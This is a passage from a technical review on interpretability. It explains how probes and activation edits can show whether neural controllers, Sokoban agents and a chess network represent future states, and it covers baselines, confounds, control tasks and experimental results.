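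### A forecast made by the probe

Let $x_t$ be the strength of the crosswind on the car at step $t$, positive from the left and negative from the right. Nothing the car does affects the wind, which follows

$$x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

At each step the wind keeps 95% of its strength and gains a random gust $\varepsilon$, which averages zero and does not depend on earlier gusts. Suppose the steering network's hidden state equals the present wind, $h_t = x_t$, so it contains no information about future gusts.

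Applying the equation five times gives $x_{t+5} = 0.95^5 x_t$ plus the later gusts. A readout refitted for that horizon therefore learns a weight of $0.95^5$, or 0.77, and reaches

$$R^2 = 0.95^{10} = 0.60$$

The forecast comes entirely from the weight of 0.77, which the regression learned from the log. The same hidden state gives the same R² for the wind five steps ago as for the wind five steps ahead. If the wind kept 99% of its strength at each step, R² at five steps would be 0.90, so the width of this curve measures how slowly the wind changes and not any property of the network.

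### Predicting the change instead

Switching the target to the change, $x_{t+5} - x_t$, lowers the score but does not remove the trap. A strong wind is more likely to weaken than to strengthen, so the present wind predicts part of its own change. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the wind, the change has a variance of $2\sigma^2(1-0.95^5)$, and the present wind accounts for $\sigma^2(1-0.95^5)^2$ of it. Therefore

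$$R^2 = \frac{1-0.95^5}{2} = 0.11$$

This R² grows with the horizon, from 0.03 at one step to 0.32 at twenty, and approaches 0.5. The change looks more predictable further ahead, even though the hidden state encodes only the present state. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, used change targets for a robot policy and also found that R² rose with the horizon. Regression to the mean alone can produce this pattern.

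### The gain over the present state

The remedy is to fit one readout of the future variable from the present state and another from the present state together with $h_t$, then report how much higher the second readout's R² is on the test episodes. When $h_t = x_t$, this gain is zero for both the future wind and its change.

Now suppose the car's camera shows upwind trees bending, so the hidden state also encodes the next gust, $\varepsilon_{t+1}$. The present wind and the next gust determine the wind one step from now, which leaves only four steps to forecast. R² at five steps then rises from 0.60 to $0.95^8 = 0.66$.

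| Steps ahead | R² for change, from $x_t$ | R² for wind, from $x_t$ | R² for wind, from $x_t$ and next gust | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

A gain of 0.065 in R² looks small partly because the present wind leaves only 0.40 of the variance unexplained. The next gust explains 16% of that remainder. For the change target, the same gust raises R² by much more, from 0.11 to 0.26, but this is also 16% of the variance that was left unexplained. Reporting this share makes results for the two targets comparable.

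Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed this two-readout comparison for language models in *Conditional probing*. Previously, researchers scored the hidden state and the baseline separately and subtracted. In the wind example, a hidden state that held the next gust but not the present wind would score 0.065 alone, 0.53 below the baseline, even though the baseline contains none of its information. Hewitt and colleagues found a milder case when they read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model with two context-sensitive layers. With separate scoring, the first layer scored 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. When both readouts also received the model's context-free word vectors, the scores were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the difference between the layers had come from information that the word vectors already supplied.

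Adding inputs to a regression never lowers R² on the training data. With 2,000 independent observations, 512 hidden units of pure noise would raise the wind's training R² by about 0.10, more than the next gust does, so only a gain on held-out episodes is evidence. The ridge penalty should apply to the hidden units, not the few baseline variables, because shrinking the baseline weights would leave the hidden state to supply information already in the baseline.

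### What belongs in the baseline

The baseline must contain the full present state, or present information that it lacks will be mistaken for anticipation in the hidden state. The oscillator shows how large this error can be. If the hidden state holds the weight's present position and velocity but the baseline holds only position, the baseline's R² for position $k$ seconds ahead is $\cos^2 k$. Adding the hidden state raises it to 1, a gain of $\sin^2 k$. At a quarter of a swing, 1.57 s, the gain is 1.00, so the hidden state looks perfectly anticipatory although it holds only the present state. Adding velocity to the baseline removes the gain at every horizon.

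Measurement error in the baseline has a similar effect. Suppose $h_t$ is again an exact copy of the wind, but the log records the wind with an error whose variance is a tenth of the wind's own. The baseline's R² at five steps falls to 0.54, and adding the hidden state restores it to 0.60. That gain of 0.054 is nearly as large as the gain from a foreseen gust. In a simulator, the investigator can avoid this problem by logging the true state. On a physical robot, the baseline consists of sensor readings, so a modest gain may only mean that the network has filtered out noise that remains in the log.

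For the same reason, the controller's latest observation is a poor baseline. A recurrent network that infers speed from a series of position measurements will beat a readout from the last measurement alone, and this advantage is evidence of memory.

### Why the present state limits what can be known about the future

Suppose the hidden state is related to the future only through the full present state $s_t$. Anyone who already had $s_t$ would then learn nothing more about $s_{t+k}$ from $h_t$. Mutual information, written $I$ and measured in bits, is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. The information that $h_t$ gives about the pair $(s_t, s_{t+k})$ splits in two ways:

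$$I(h_t;s_t) + I(h_t;s_{t+k}\mid s_t) = I(h_t;s_{t+k}) + I(h_t;s_t\mid s_{t+k})$$

The second term on the left is zero by assumption, and the last term on the right cannot be negative. It follows that

$$I(h_t;s_{t+k}) \le I(h_t;s_t)$$

This is an example of the data-processing inequality. A noisy copy of the wind that accounts for 90% of its variance carries 1.66 bits of information about the present wind but only 0.56 bits about the wind five steps later.

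The inequality applies to the full state, not to each variable in it. In the oscillator, $x + 0.5v$ gave an R² of 0.80 for the present position and 1.00 for the position 0.46 s later. It carries the same amount of information about the full state at both times, because the motion loses no information, but more of it is about position at the later time. One variable can therefore be decoded best at a future time even if the hidden state represents only the present.

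In a world that the controller cannot affect, the full present state by definition contains all the available information about the future, so the hidden state cannot add any. A true gain in information there means that the baseline lacks a variable or that the log has misaligned rows. In the gust example, the hidden state gave a gain over a baseline of the present wind. But if bending trees reveal the next gust, the trees are part of the state, and including them in the baseline would remove the gain.

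*The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) compares the same two quantities for a physical system driven by a random signal: the information its state holds about the present signal and about the next one. It proves that the difference is proportional to the average energy the system wastes when the signal changes. The paper assumes that the system has no influence on the signal. This is nearly true of a thermometer in a large room, but not of a controller, whose purpose is to change its surroundings.

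### The controller's own actions

Let $x_t$ now be the car's sideways offset from the middle of the lane, which the steering command $u_t$ can change:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + u_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Suppose the network is exploring, so it picks $u_t$ at random, independently of the offset, and the commands vary as much as the disturbances do. A hidden state that holds only $u_t$ carries no information about the present offset, but it predicts the next one with an R² of 0.05. The inequality fails because the command links the hidden state to the future without passing through the present state. For the offset five steps ahead, the present offset alone gives an R² of 0.60, and adding the hidden state raises it to 0.63. The hidden state adds this information about the future only because it holds the controller's next command, which requires no model of how the car moves.

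Feedback breaks the inequality only if the commands depend on something outside the environment's present state, such as exploration noise, memories of earlier observations or an instruction to turn left at the next junction. If each command were a fixed function of the present state, the baseline would already determine it. Derpich, Silva and Østergaard (2013), in *Fundamental Inequalities and Identities Involving Mutual and Directed Informations in Closed-Loop Systems*, describe the same difficulty in control over a communication channel. One earlier result required the decoder, which turns received signals into commands, to be deterministic, because randomness inside it could break the required chain of dependence once its commands fed back into the system. Derpich and colleagues prove a version that holds under feedback by replacing mutual information with *directed information*, which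 counts at each step only what inputs up to that time add about the current output, given the earlier outputs.

This confound especially affects robot policies, because many of them choose a block of future actions at once. Because different actions can lead to different outcomes from the same scene, the policy in *ForeAct3D* (2026) gives the planned actions to the part of the network that predicts the future, but not to the part that describes the present. *AdaPolicy* (2026) trains a policy to predict its next block of actions. On one simulated block-stacking task, a linear readout of that policy's features had an error of 9.44 pixels at 48 steps ahead, against 17.62 for a policy without that training. Better knowledge of either the scene's dynamics or the robot's own upcoming actions could explain the difference. The same ambiguity arises in Kim and colleagues' ridge readouts. Features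 from one image encoder predicted an object's displacement over the next 24 frames with an R² of 0.80, but they also predicted the robot's next 24 actions with an R² of 0.63.

The test adds the current action to the baseline and checks whether the hidden state still improves the prediction. In the lane example, a baseline of $x_t$ and $u_t$ reaches 0.63 at five steps without the hidden state, and adding the hidden state gives no further gain. If a policy commits to a block of actions and executes it without new observations, the baseline should include the whole block.

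The baseline should not include actions chosen later. Suppose the hidden state contains an aim, such as moving half a metre left to pass a cyclist, and each later command depends on the gap between that aim and the car's offset at the time. The offset at that moment, including the effect of any gust in between, could then be calculated from the aim and the later command. Adding $h_t$ to a baseline with later commands would therefore raise R², even though $h_t$ contains no information about the gusts. For this reason, the regression is cleanest over a single action. Longer horizons require action sequences fixed in advance, or interventions such as matched states and edits to the hidden activity.

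### What a limited readout can still detect

If the baseline includes the full state and the current action, the hidden state adds no information about the next step, even in a network with an excellent forward model. The model computes its prediction from the action and an estimate of the present state, so an unlimited readout could derive everything in the prediction from the baseline. Testing for extra information would therefore never detect a forward model.

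Computation can make information easier to extract without adding any. Hewitt and colleagues compare an encrypted document with its plain text. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but the encrypted version is of little use to a reader without the key. They therefore measure information relative to a family of readouts, such as all linear ones. Processing can increase this kind of information, so the data-processing inequality does not limit the R² of a linear readout.

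The bouncing ball moves at constant speed between walls 1 m apart and is equally likely to be at any position and moving in either direction. The task is to read out its position after it travels another half metre. A linear readout from present position and direction reaches an R² of 0.75, all of it from direction, because a ball moving right always ends up in the right half. If the network has computed the rebound and its hidden state holds the later position, a linear readout from the hidden state reaches an R² of 1.00. A nonlinear baseline fitted to present position and direction would learn the rebound, and the gain of 0.25 would disappear. A forward model inside the network should therefore produce a gain with linear readouts that vanishes with flexible ones.

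Other computations can also produce this gain. In this example, the ball's later position is 0.5 m plus or minus its present distance from the nearer wall, depending on its direction. A hidden unit that encoded this distance, with its sign set by the ball's direction, would give the same gain while describing only the present. The regression shows that the network performs a nonlinear computation that makes the future easier to decode, but not that the computation is for prediction.

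The same question of purpose arises in research on language models. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) contrasts *pre-caching*, in which a model computes features that are useless for the present word but useful for later ones, with *breadcrumbs*, in which the features that best serve the present word also happen to serve later ones. Its experiments, which included training models with no incentive to prepare for later words, found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2 and more in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) fitted linear readouts of words up to five places further ahead in Gemma 2. Features that owed more to pre-caching tended to contribute less to these readouts. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation, so a good readout of future words can come largely from features that serve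 the present one.

### Further controls

**Persistence.** The simplest control is a forecast that nothing will change. For the wind, this forecast has an R² of 0.55 at five steps and −0.28 at twenty. Beating it rules out copying, but multiplying the present wind by 0.77 also beats it. Kim and colleagues judge predicted camera images on a scale where copying the present image scores 0 and the image decoded from the true future features scores 1.

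**Raw inputs and untrained networks.** A readout fitted to the controller's inputs shows what information was available without the network. If the network is recurrent, it receives a history of observations and actions, so this readout should receive the same history. A second readout, fitted to a copy of the network with random weights, shows how much comes from the architecture. This control matters for the bouncing ball because a linear readout can approximate the rebound from hundreds of random nonlinear functions of position and direction. An untrained recurrent network also retains recent inputs, from which a readout can recover velocity. Only the trained network's advantage over both comparisons is evidence of learning.

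Shuffling the labels rules out chance and overfitting, but not extrapolation. The copy of the present wind scores 0.60 on real labels and about zero on shuffled ones, so it passes this test. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the shuffle ten times and reports one minus the ratio of the real error to the average shuffled error. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) fits its shuffled control to the simulator's true state instead of to any network, so that every network is compared with the same reference error.

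If every run follows a similar course, a probe can predict where the car is going from a hidden state that holds only the time since the start. Shuffling the labels across runs, but only among hidden states from the same time step, can rule out this shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control in language models, where the outcome its probes predict is more common early in a chain of reasoning. It shuffles the labels only among hidden states from the same position in the chain. The real probes still beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

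In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They build a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the probe can learn only by memorising the pairs. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a layer of 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting that layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

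To adapt the idea to a controller, the investigator can divide the arena into small cells and give each cell a random value. A probe that learns these values from the hidden state can compute almost any function of present position, perhaps including the position a second later. Its success in predicting the real future position would then be weak evidence that the network itself represents that position.

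The reverse inference is weaker, because a good score on the control task may reflect the hidden state as much as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method scored 74.48% on random word labels. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode the information a random task needs. A representation that clearly identifies each word makes random word labels easy to learn, and one that gives position precisely would do the same for random cell values. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as inconclusive, which seems right here.

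**Correlated samples.** A hidden unit that varies as slowly as the wind can match it by chance. Over a single run of 200 steps, the expected R² between the wind and an unrelated unit of this kind is about 0.10, compared with 0.005 if the samples were independent. This chance match is larger than the gain from a foreseen gust, so the investigator should also compute the gain with targets from other runs.

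### Curve shapes and their causes

Most shapes have several possible causes, so the last column of this table is the useful one. "Gain" is the rise in test R² from adding the hidden state to the baseline.

| Shape of the curve | Possible causes | Deciding control |
|---|---|---|
| R² highest at the present, with a slow fall on both sides | A slow variable and a readout that extrapolates; or some anticipation as well | Gain over the full present state |
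| R² high and flat over many horizons | Predictable motion; runs that all follow the same course; a stored plan | Gain over the full state and planned actions; shuffling within each time step |
| R² for one variable highest in the future | A mixture of position and velocity; a coming command; a log shifted by one row | Velocity, then the current action, in the baseline; the random-event check on the log |
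| R² for change rising with the horizon | Regression to the mean; slow trends; anticipation | R² for change from the present state alone |
| Gain over position that grows with the horizon | Present velocity, or another state variable missing from the baseline | The full state in the baseline |
| Gain over the full state one step ahead | The command about to go out; a computed prediction | The current action in the baseline |
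| Gain over state and action with linear readouts only | A forward model; other nonlinear features of the present | An untrained network; then interventions |
| Gain over state and action that survives flexible readouts | A missing or badly measured state variable; misaligned rows; accidental drift | A fuller baseline; the random-event check; targets from other runs |

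## Interventions on the task and on the network

The present and the future are hard to separate in recorded runs because a given situation usually leads to the same outcome. An investigator can separate them by changing the task so that one present state leads to different futures, or by editing the hidden state and observing what the controller does.

### One present state, several futures

Suppose the car is approaching a fork at 10 m/s, and an instruction the network received 20 s ago determines which branch to take. In a matched-state design, the investigator replays the same approach twice, once after the instruction "left" and once after "right". Recorded steering commands control the car in both runs, so its position, speed and heading match at every moment. If a readout of the car's position 3 s ahead differs between the runs, the difference must come from the instruction, because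 a probe that extrapolates from the present state would give the same position both times.

The hidden state could still differ between the runs because it stores the word "left", without any forecast. Varying the distance to the fork helps separate a stored instruction from a forecast. If the branches leave the road at 30° and the fork is 20 m ahead, in 3 s the car will be 10 m past the fork and 5 m to one side. If the fork is only 10 m ahead, the car will be 10 m to one side, but the stored word will be the same. A linear readout cannot multiply an instruction by a distance, so if it recovers all four offsets (5 m and 10 m, left and right), the network has already combined the two. The converse test closes the left branch, so that both instructions lead right. A forecast of position should then be the same in both runs, while a memory of the instruction would still differ.

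### A sudden push

Suppose the car is driving along the middle of the lane, its sensors have no delay, and the investigator gives it a push that adds 1 m/s of sideways velocity. The network has no advance information about the push, so any forecast that spans it must be wrong. If the network forecasts 0.3 s ahead, its forecast from 0.1 s before the push will miss the car's position by 0.2 m, ignoring any steering correction. A readout that gets this position right suggests that the log is misaligned or that some cue revealed the push in advance.

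The first reading after the push is more informative because the car's velocity has changed but the car has not yet moved sideways. An output that gives the present position should stay at zero, while a forecast for 0.3 s ahead should jump by 0.3 m. Dividing the jump by the change in velocity gives the forecast horizon. If the sensors report only position, the network has to infer the velocity from several readings, so the forecast will change gradually.

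This works only for an output the controller computes itself, because a probe refitted to predict 0.3 s ahead would extrapolate the same jump from the present velocity.

### Removing gravity

Altered physics looks like a way around this problem, since a forecast has to assume some physics. Take a robot that learned to catch balls under normal gravity. In 0.3 s, gravity lowers a ball by

$$\tfrac12 g t^2 = \tfrac12 \times 9.8 \times 0.3^2 = 0.44\ \text{m}$$

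If the investigator turns off gravity in the simulator, a forecast that still includes gravity will be 0.44 m too low. A readout with exactly this error seems to show that the network simulates falling.

However, a probe makes the same error from the present state alone. Let the hidden state hold only the ball's height $y$ and upward velocity $v$. A probe fitted under normal gravity for 0.3 s ahead learns

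$$\hat y_{t+0.3} = y + 0.3\,v - 0.44$$

Without gravity, the true height after 0.3 s is $y + 0.3v$, so the probe's estimate is 0.44 m too low because its intercept includes the fall due to gravity. Refitting the probe without gravity does not help, because the new intercept would also hide the error of a network whose own predictions still include gravity.

The test therefore has to use a built-in readout or the controller's behaviour. If the robot's hand arrives 0.44 m below the ball, the controller itself has allowed for gravity. This miss does not show whether the controller estimates the ball's present or future height, because an estimate of the present height from a reading 0.3 s old would contain the same error. The behaviour also does not show how the controller allows for gravity. It may compute the ball's later position and send the hand there, or its weights may map the present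 height and velocity directly to a motor command. Throws of different lengths would not distinguish these two mechanisms, since training a direct mapping on many flight times would also make it account for the drop growing with the square of the time. Finding out which quantity the controller uses requires changing that quantity inside the network.

### Editing the hidden state

The basic edit adds a multiple of a readout's direction to the hidden state:

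$$h_t' = h_t + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $w$ is the readout's weight vector and $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. The edit changes the readout's output by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$ whatever the network represents, so the evidence has to come from whether the controller's behaviour changes in the way the supposed content implies.

Shifting the car's represented position to the left should make the steering network steer right, whether that position is the present one or a forecast. The test is useful only where the two would lead to different actions, as with the ball that bounces between walls 1 m apart. Suppose the controller moves a paddle to where the ball will be after it has travelled another half metre. A ball at 0.7 m and moving right will hit the wall and end at 0.8 m. If the investigator shifts the represented present position to 0.8 m, the expected landing point after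 the bounce should become 0.7 m, so the paddle should move left. If the edited direction instead represents the landing point, the same 0.1 m shift to the right should move the paddle right.

| Edit, 0.1 m to the right | Ball at 0.2 m, no bounce | Ball at 0.7 m, one bounce |
|---|---|---|
| None | Paddle goes to 0.7 m | Paddle goes to 0.8 m |
| Present position | 0.8 m | 0.7 m |
| Predicted landing point | 0.8 m | 0.9 m |

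The two edits have opposite effects before a bounce but the same effect on throws without one, so an experiment that averaged over all throws could miss the difference.

In practice the present and future directions may overlap, so that an edit along either one changes both readouts. The investigator can use only the part of the future direction that leaves the present readout unchanged, but the edit must then be larger. If the cosine of the angle between the directions is 0.9, it must be 2.3 times as large to move the future readout by the same amount. Large edits can push the hidden state outside its normal range, where the network's behaviour may change simply because it malfunctions. *Activation patching*, which replaces the activity with activity recorded in another run, reduces this risk, although the patched part can still conflict with the rest of the network.

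Edits of the same size along random directions show how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone, but they are a weak control. In a hidden state of 512 units, a random edit typically changes a given readout by only about 4% as much as an edit along the readout's own direction. It also does not test whether that direction carries present or future position. A better comparison for a supposed forecast is an equally large edit to the network's representation of the present state.

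### An edit scored only by its size

Zhang shifted hidden states in the middle of IRIS, a learned game simulator, along the directions of probes for the ball and paddle in Breakout. Zhang then measured how much the simulator's predictions changed, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The divergence had a correlation of 0.97 with the size of the edit for each of the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the simulator uses these representations.

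Edits along almost any direction would give this result. For small edits, the KL divergence grows roughly as the square of the edit's size, and numbers spread evenly upwards from zero have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares. The experiment did not test whether the predicted ball moved in the direction of the edit, and it had no random-direction control. Edits to the paddle had about 16 times the effect of edits to the ball, which Zhang takes as a sign that the simulator relies more on the paddle. But all the edits had the same length in the hidden state, which may not correspond to the same distance on the screen.

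The probes also decoded each variable from the same frame as the hidden state, so even a well-controlled edit would have tested a representation of the present. To test for a predicted position, an investigator would fit a second probe to the ball's position several frames later and compare edits based on each probe just before a bounce.

### Sokoban agents and their plans

The most extensive set of edits to supposed representations of the future comes from work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator. Its recurrent network has three layers. Each layer updates three times per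 move, and its hidden state has 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board.

They fitted linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each label was one of four directions or "never". The labels depend on the rest of the episode, so the investigators could assign them only after it ended. A probe with 160 weights, applied to the hidden state at a single square, far outperformed a probe on the raw board at that square. Widening the input to the surrounding 3-by-3 patch improved the raw-board probe a great deal and the hidden-state probe very little.

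That baseline is weaker than the full present state, because a patch of board does not contain the whole route. A flexible enough probe could in principle work out much of what the agent will do from the entire board, so the results show only that the network represents its future moves in a form that is easy to read. Showing that the network uses this information requires editing its internal representation of those moves.

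Bush and colleagues designed two kinds of level, each with a short and a long solution. In one, the agent chose between routes for walking to the boxes, and in the other, between routes for pushing a box to its target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They intervened by adding the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. There were 25 designs of each kind, which they reflected and rotated to produce 200 levels. As a control, they used vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives the average success rates in percent over five probes, with standard deviations.

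| Edited layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The box results at layer 3 are the most persuasive, although success rates are higher for the agent's path. Random edits also sent the agent the long way in about 30% of cases, with very wide variation, probably because any disruption on the short path leaves the long one as the alternative. A representation of the present could also explain the agent's results. Walls are squares that the agent never steps onto, so the vector for "never" may just represent "wall", and the agent would then avoid the short path as if it were blocked. When Bush and colleagues left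 out the "never" part of the edit, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route.

A further experiment used only directional vectors, without the "never" vector. It tested the agent on 200 levels that it normally fails, in which the obvious first move, pushing a nearby box onto the nearest target, blocks a corridor that the agent will need later. The investigators added, for example, a vector at the corridor entrance for a later step into the corridor. With suitable layers and strengths, the agent then pushed the box out of the way and solved such levels. An edit about a later move had changed the first move, as it should if the agent was following a plan. Malfunction is unlikely to explain better play, and edits from trained probes beat random ones in most conditions. In layer 2, however, a vector for the box's push did no better than a random one, although a vector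 for the agent's step was very successful.

The agent can also solve most of these levels if the investigators hold it still for a few steps at the start. Holding it still amounts to a matched-state test, because the board stays the same while the network keeps computing. During five such steps on ordinary levels, the probes became steadily better at predicting the agent's later moves, so the hidden state was gaining usable information about the future.

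To test an unannounced disturbance, Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route in the middle of an episode. In all five examples they show, the decoded plan ran through the square where the wall would appear, and the network formed another route within a few steps of the change. When they instead removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three of five examples and stayed on the old route in two. The two failures suggest that the network stored the decoded route instead of recalculating it from each board. Comparing these agents with ones that started on the altered board would test this directly. These examples are illustrations and do not show how often either outcome occurs.

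### Edits on standard levels

All these edits used purpose-built levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar agent on difficult levels from a standard collection. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and call it *causally represented* only if a simple probe can predict the actions from the hidden state and changing the hidden state changes the actions to match the probe. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4%, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

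They edited the hidden state no more than necessary. If $p$ is the probe's weight vector for a chosen direction, the edit is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)$$

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's output to at least $\alpha$, and it does nothing if the output is already that high. They also set the outputs for the other directions to zero. Over 24,000 attempts, the box moved in the chosen direction in 49.3% of cases. Editing the agent's direction succeeded in 7.1%, and editing which box the agent would push next in 5.5%. The agent-direction probe had an F1 score of 72.3%, so a probe can read a future variable well from activity that has little effect on behaviour when edited.

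Taufeeque and colleagues also report a best-case success rate of 82.5% for box directions, counting a success if any of the three alternative directions works. They introduced this measure because the agent resists pushes that would trap a box. But three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance, would succeed at least once in 87% of cases, so the best-case figure adds little information beyond the 49.3% average. In most cases, the agent also formed a better plan after the edits imposing a poor one stopped. We would expect this if the network keeps checking its plan against the board, but it may also reflect contradictory information that the edits left at other squares.

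The two groups differ on how the agent forms its plan. Bush and colleagues describe a parallel search that runs forward from boxes and backward from targets and evaluates routes along the way. Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of the value of competing plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search explicitly. Under either account, the edits support the claim that the agent stores a plan.

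### Is a stored plan a predicted state?

One could object that this is not a representation of the future, because a list of intended actions is not a predicted state. A driver can intend to turn left without picturing where the car will end up. The labels for boxes partly answer this objection, because "a box will be pushed right off this square" implies that a box will be on this square and then on the next. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) provides a further answer by examining the network's weights directly.

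Taufeeque and colleagues found that single *channels*, each holding one number per square, carry the plan. High activity at a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from there. The weights that connect these channels from one update to the next copy activity from a square to its neighbour in the channel's direction. This extends a planned push to the right by marking the next square, where the box would then be. Negative activity at walls stops the extension and can travel back along the path to erase its last steps. Because this one-square shift matches how a push moves a box, the researchers describe the weights as part of a learned transition model.

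They also tested whether the channels store the plan or recompute it from the current board. At each step, they set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recalculate it from the current observation and the other channels. Doing this to the 59 channels that carry paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points for the other 37. To compare equal numbers of channels, they repeated the test on random sets of 37 path channels and found a drop of 41.3 points. The agent therefore relies on information carried over from earlier steps. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, one set of channels holds the second push well before the first has happened, so the square's current contents could not account for both.

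High success rates in redirecting the agent are weaker evidence for a plan than the results from the corridor levels, where the edit concerned a later step. In the same study, the highest success rate, 99.7%, came from editing channels that hold only the agent's next action, compared with 86.3% for channels that represent box movements. Editing the next-action channels is expected to change the next move because they hold the action the network is about to output.

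The objection still partly holds. The channels encode which way a box will leave each square, but they separate the near from the distant future only roughly, at around ten steps. They don't encode a complete board for any particular later moment, so they have no single horizon. In a deterministic game, the present board and the plan together determine every later board, just as the car's state and its pending commands determine its next position. The weights show that the network computes part of those later boards, namely where the boxes go.

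### Look-ahead in a chess network

In an earlier study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for future moves in a much larger network, the one that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. They ran it without the program's usual search through possible continuations, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

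They chose puzzles with a single winning line. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn separately. They started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that Leela failed and those that a weaker network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve the latter, which left about 22,500.

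Their main test was activation patching. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, for example by removing one piece, in a way that changed Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on the original board and replaced its activity at one square and layer with activity from the altered board. At layer 10, replacing the activity at the destination of the third move reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving out the altered square and the destination of the first move as well, the most sensitive of the remaining 61 squares gave an average reduction of only 0.55.

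This alone does not show that the network represents a future move, because h4 in the example may matter for some present reason, such as how exposed the black king is along that file. A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. Some of Leela's attention heads, which pass information between squares, connect squares according to how a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues cut the connections from the third move's destination square, but only in the heads for the piece that would arrive there. In the example, they cut the connections from h4 in the rook heads, although no rook stood on h4 yet. The log-odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while cutting connections in the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network was apparently computing what the piece would do from a square it had not yet reached.

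They also traced how the later move could influence the first. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Removing that connection had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe modelled on this head identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

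These results apply to difficult tactical positions that Leela solves correctly, because the puzzles were selected that way. In 83% of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by which moves share a square and found that the layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move goes elsewhere. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz also extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy was lower for later moves, but even at the seventh it was higher than that of a probe on a random network. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, altering the squares of one line often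 made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it evaluates more than one continuation.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) separates what the same network computes from what it plays by converting the activity at each layer into a choice of move. The study collected 8,648 puzzles in which some middle layer chose the correct move but the final output did not. In these puzzles, patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The network usually replaced a sacrifice or a check with a quieter move.

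Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, so they edited layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. They also compared the edit with random directions on a separate general set of 10,000 puzzles. The edit raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the random controls, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Someone who looked only at the moves Leela played before the edit would have counted all 8,648 positions as failures of look-ahead.

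## Results from reinforcement-learning agents

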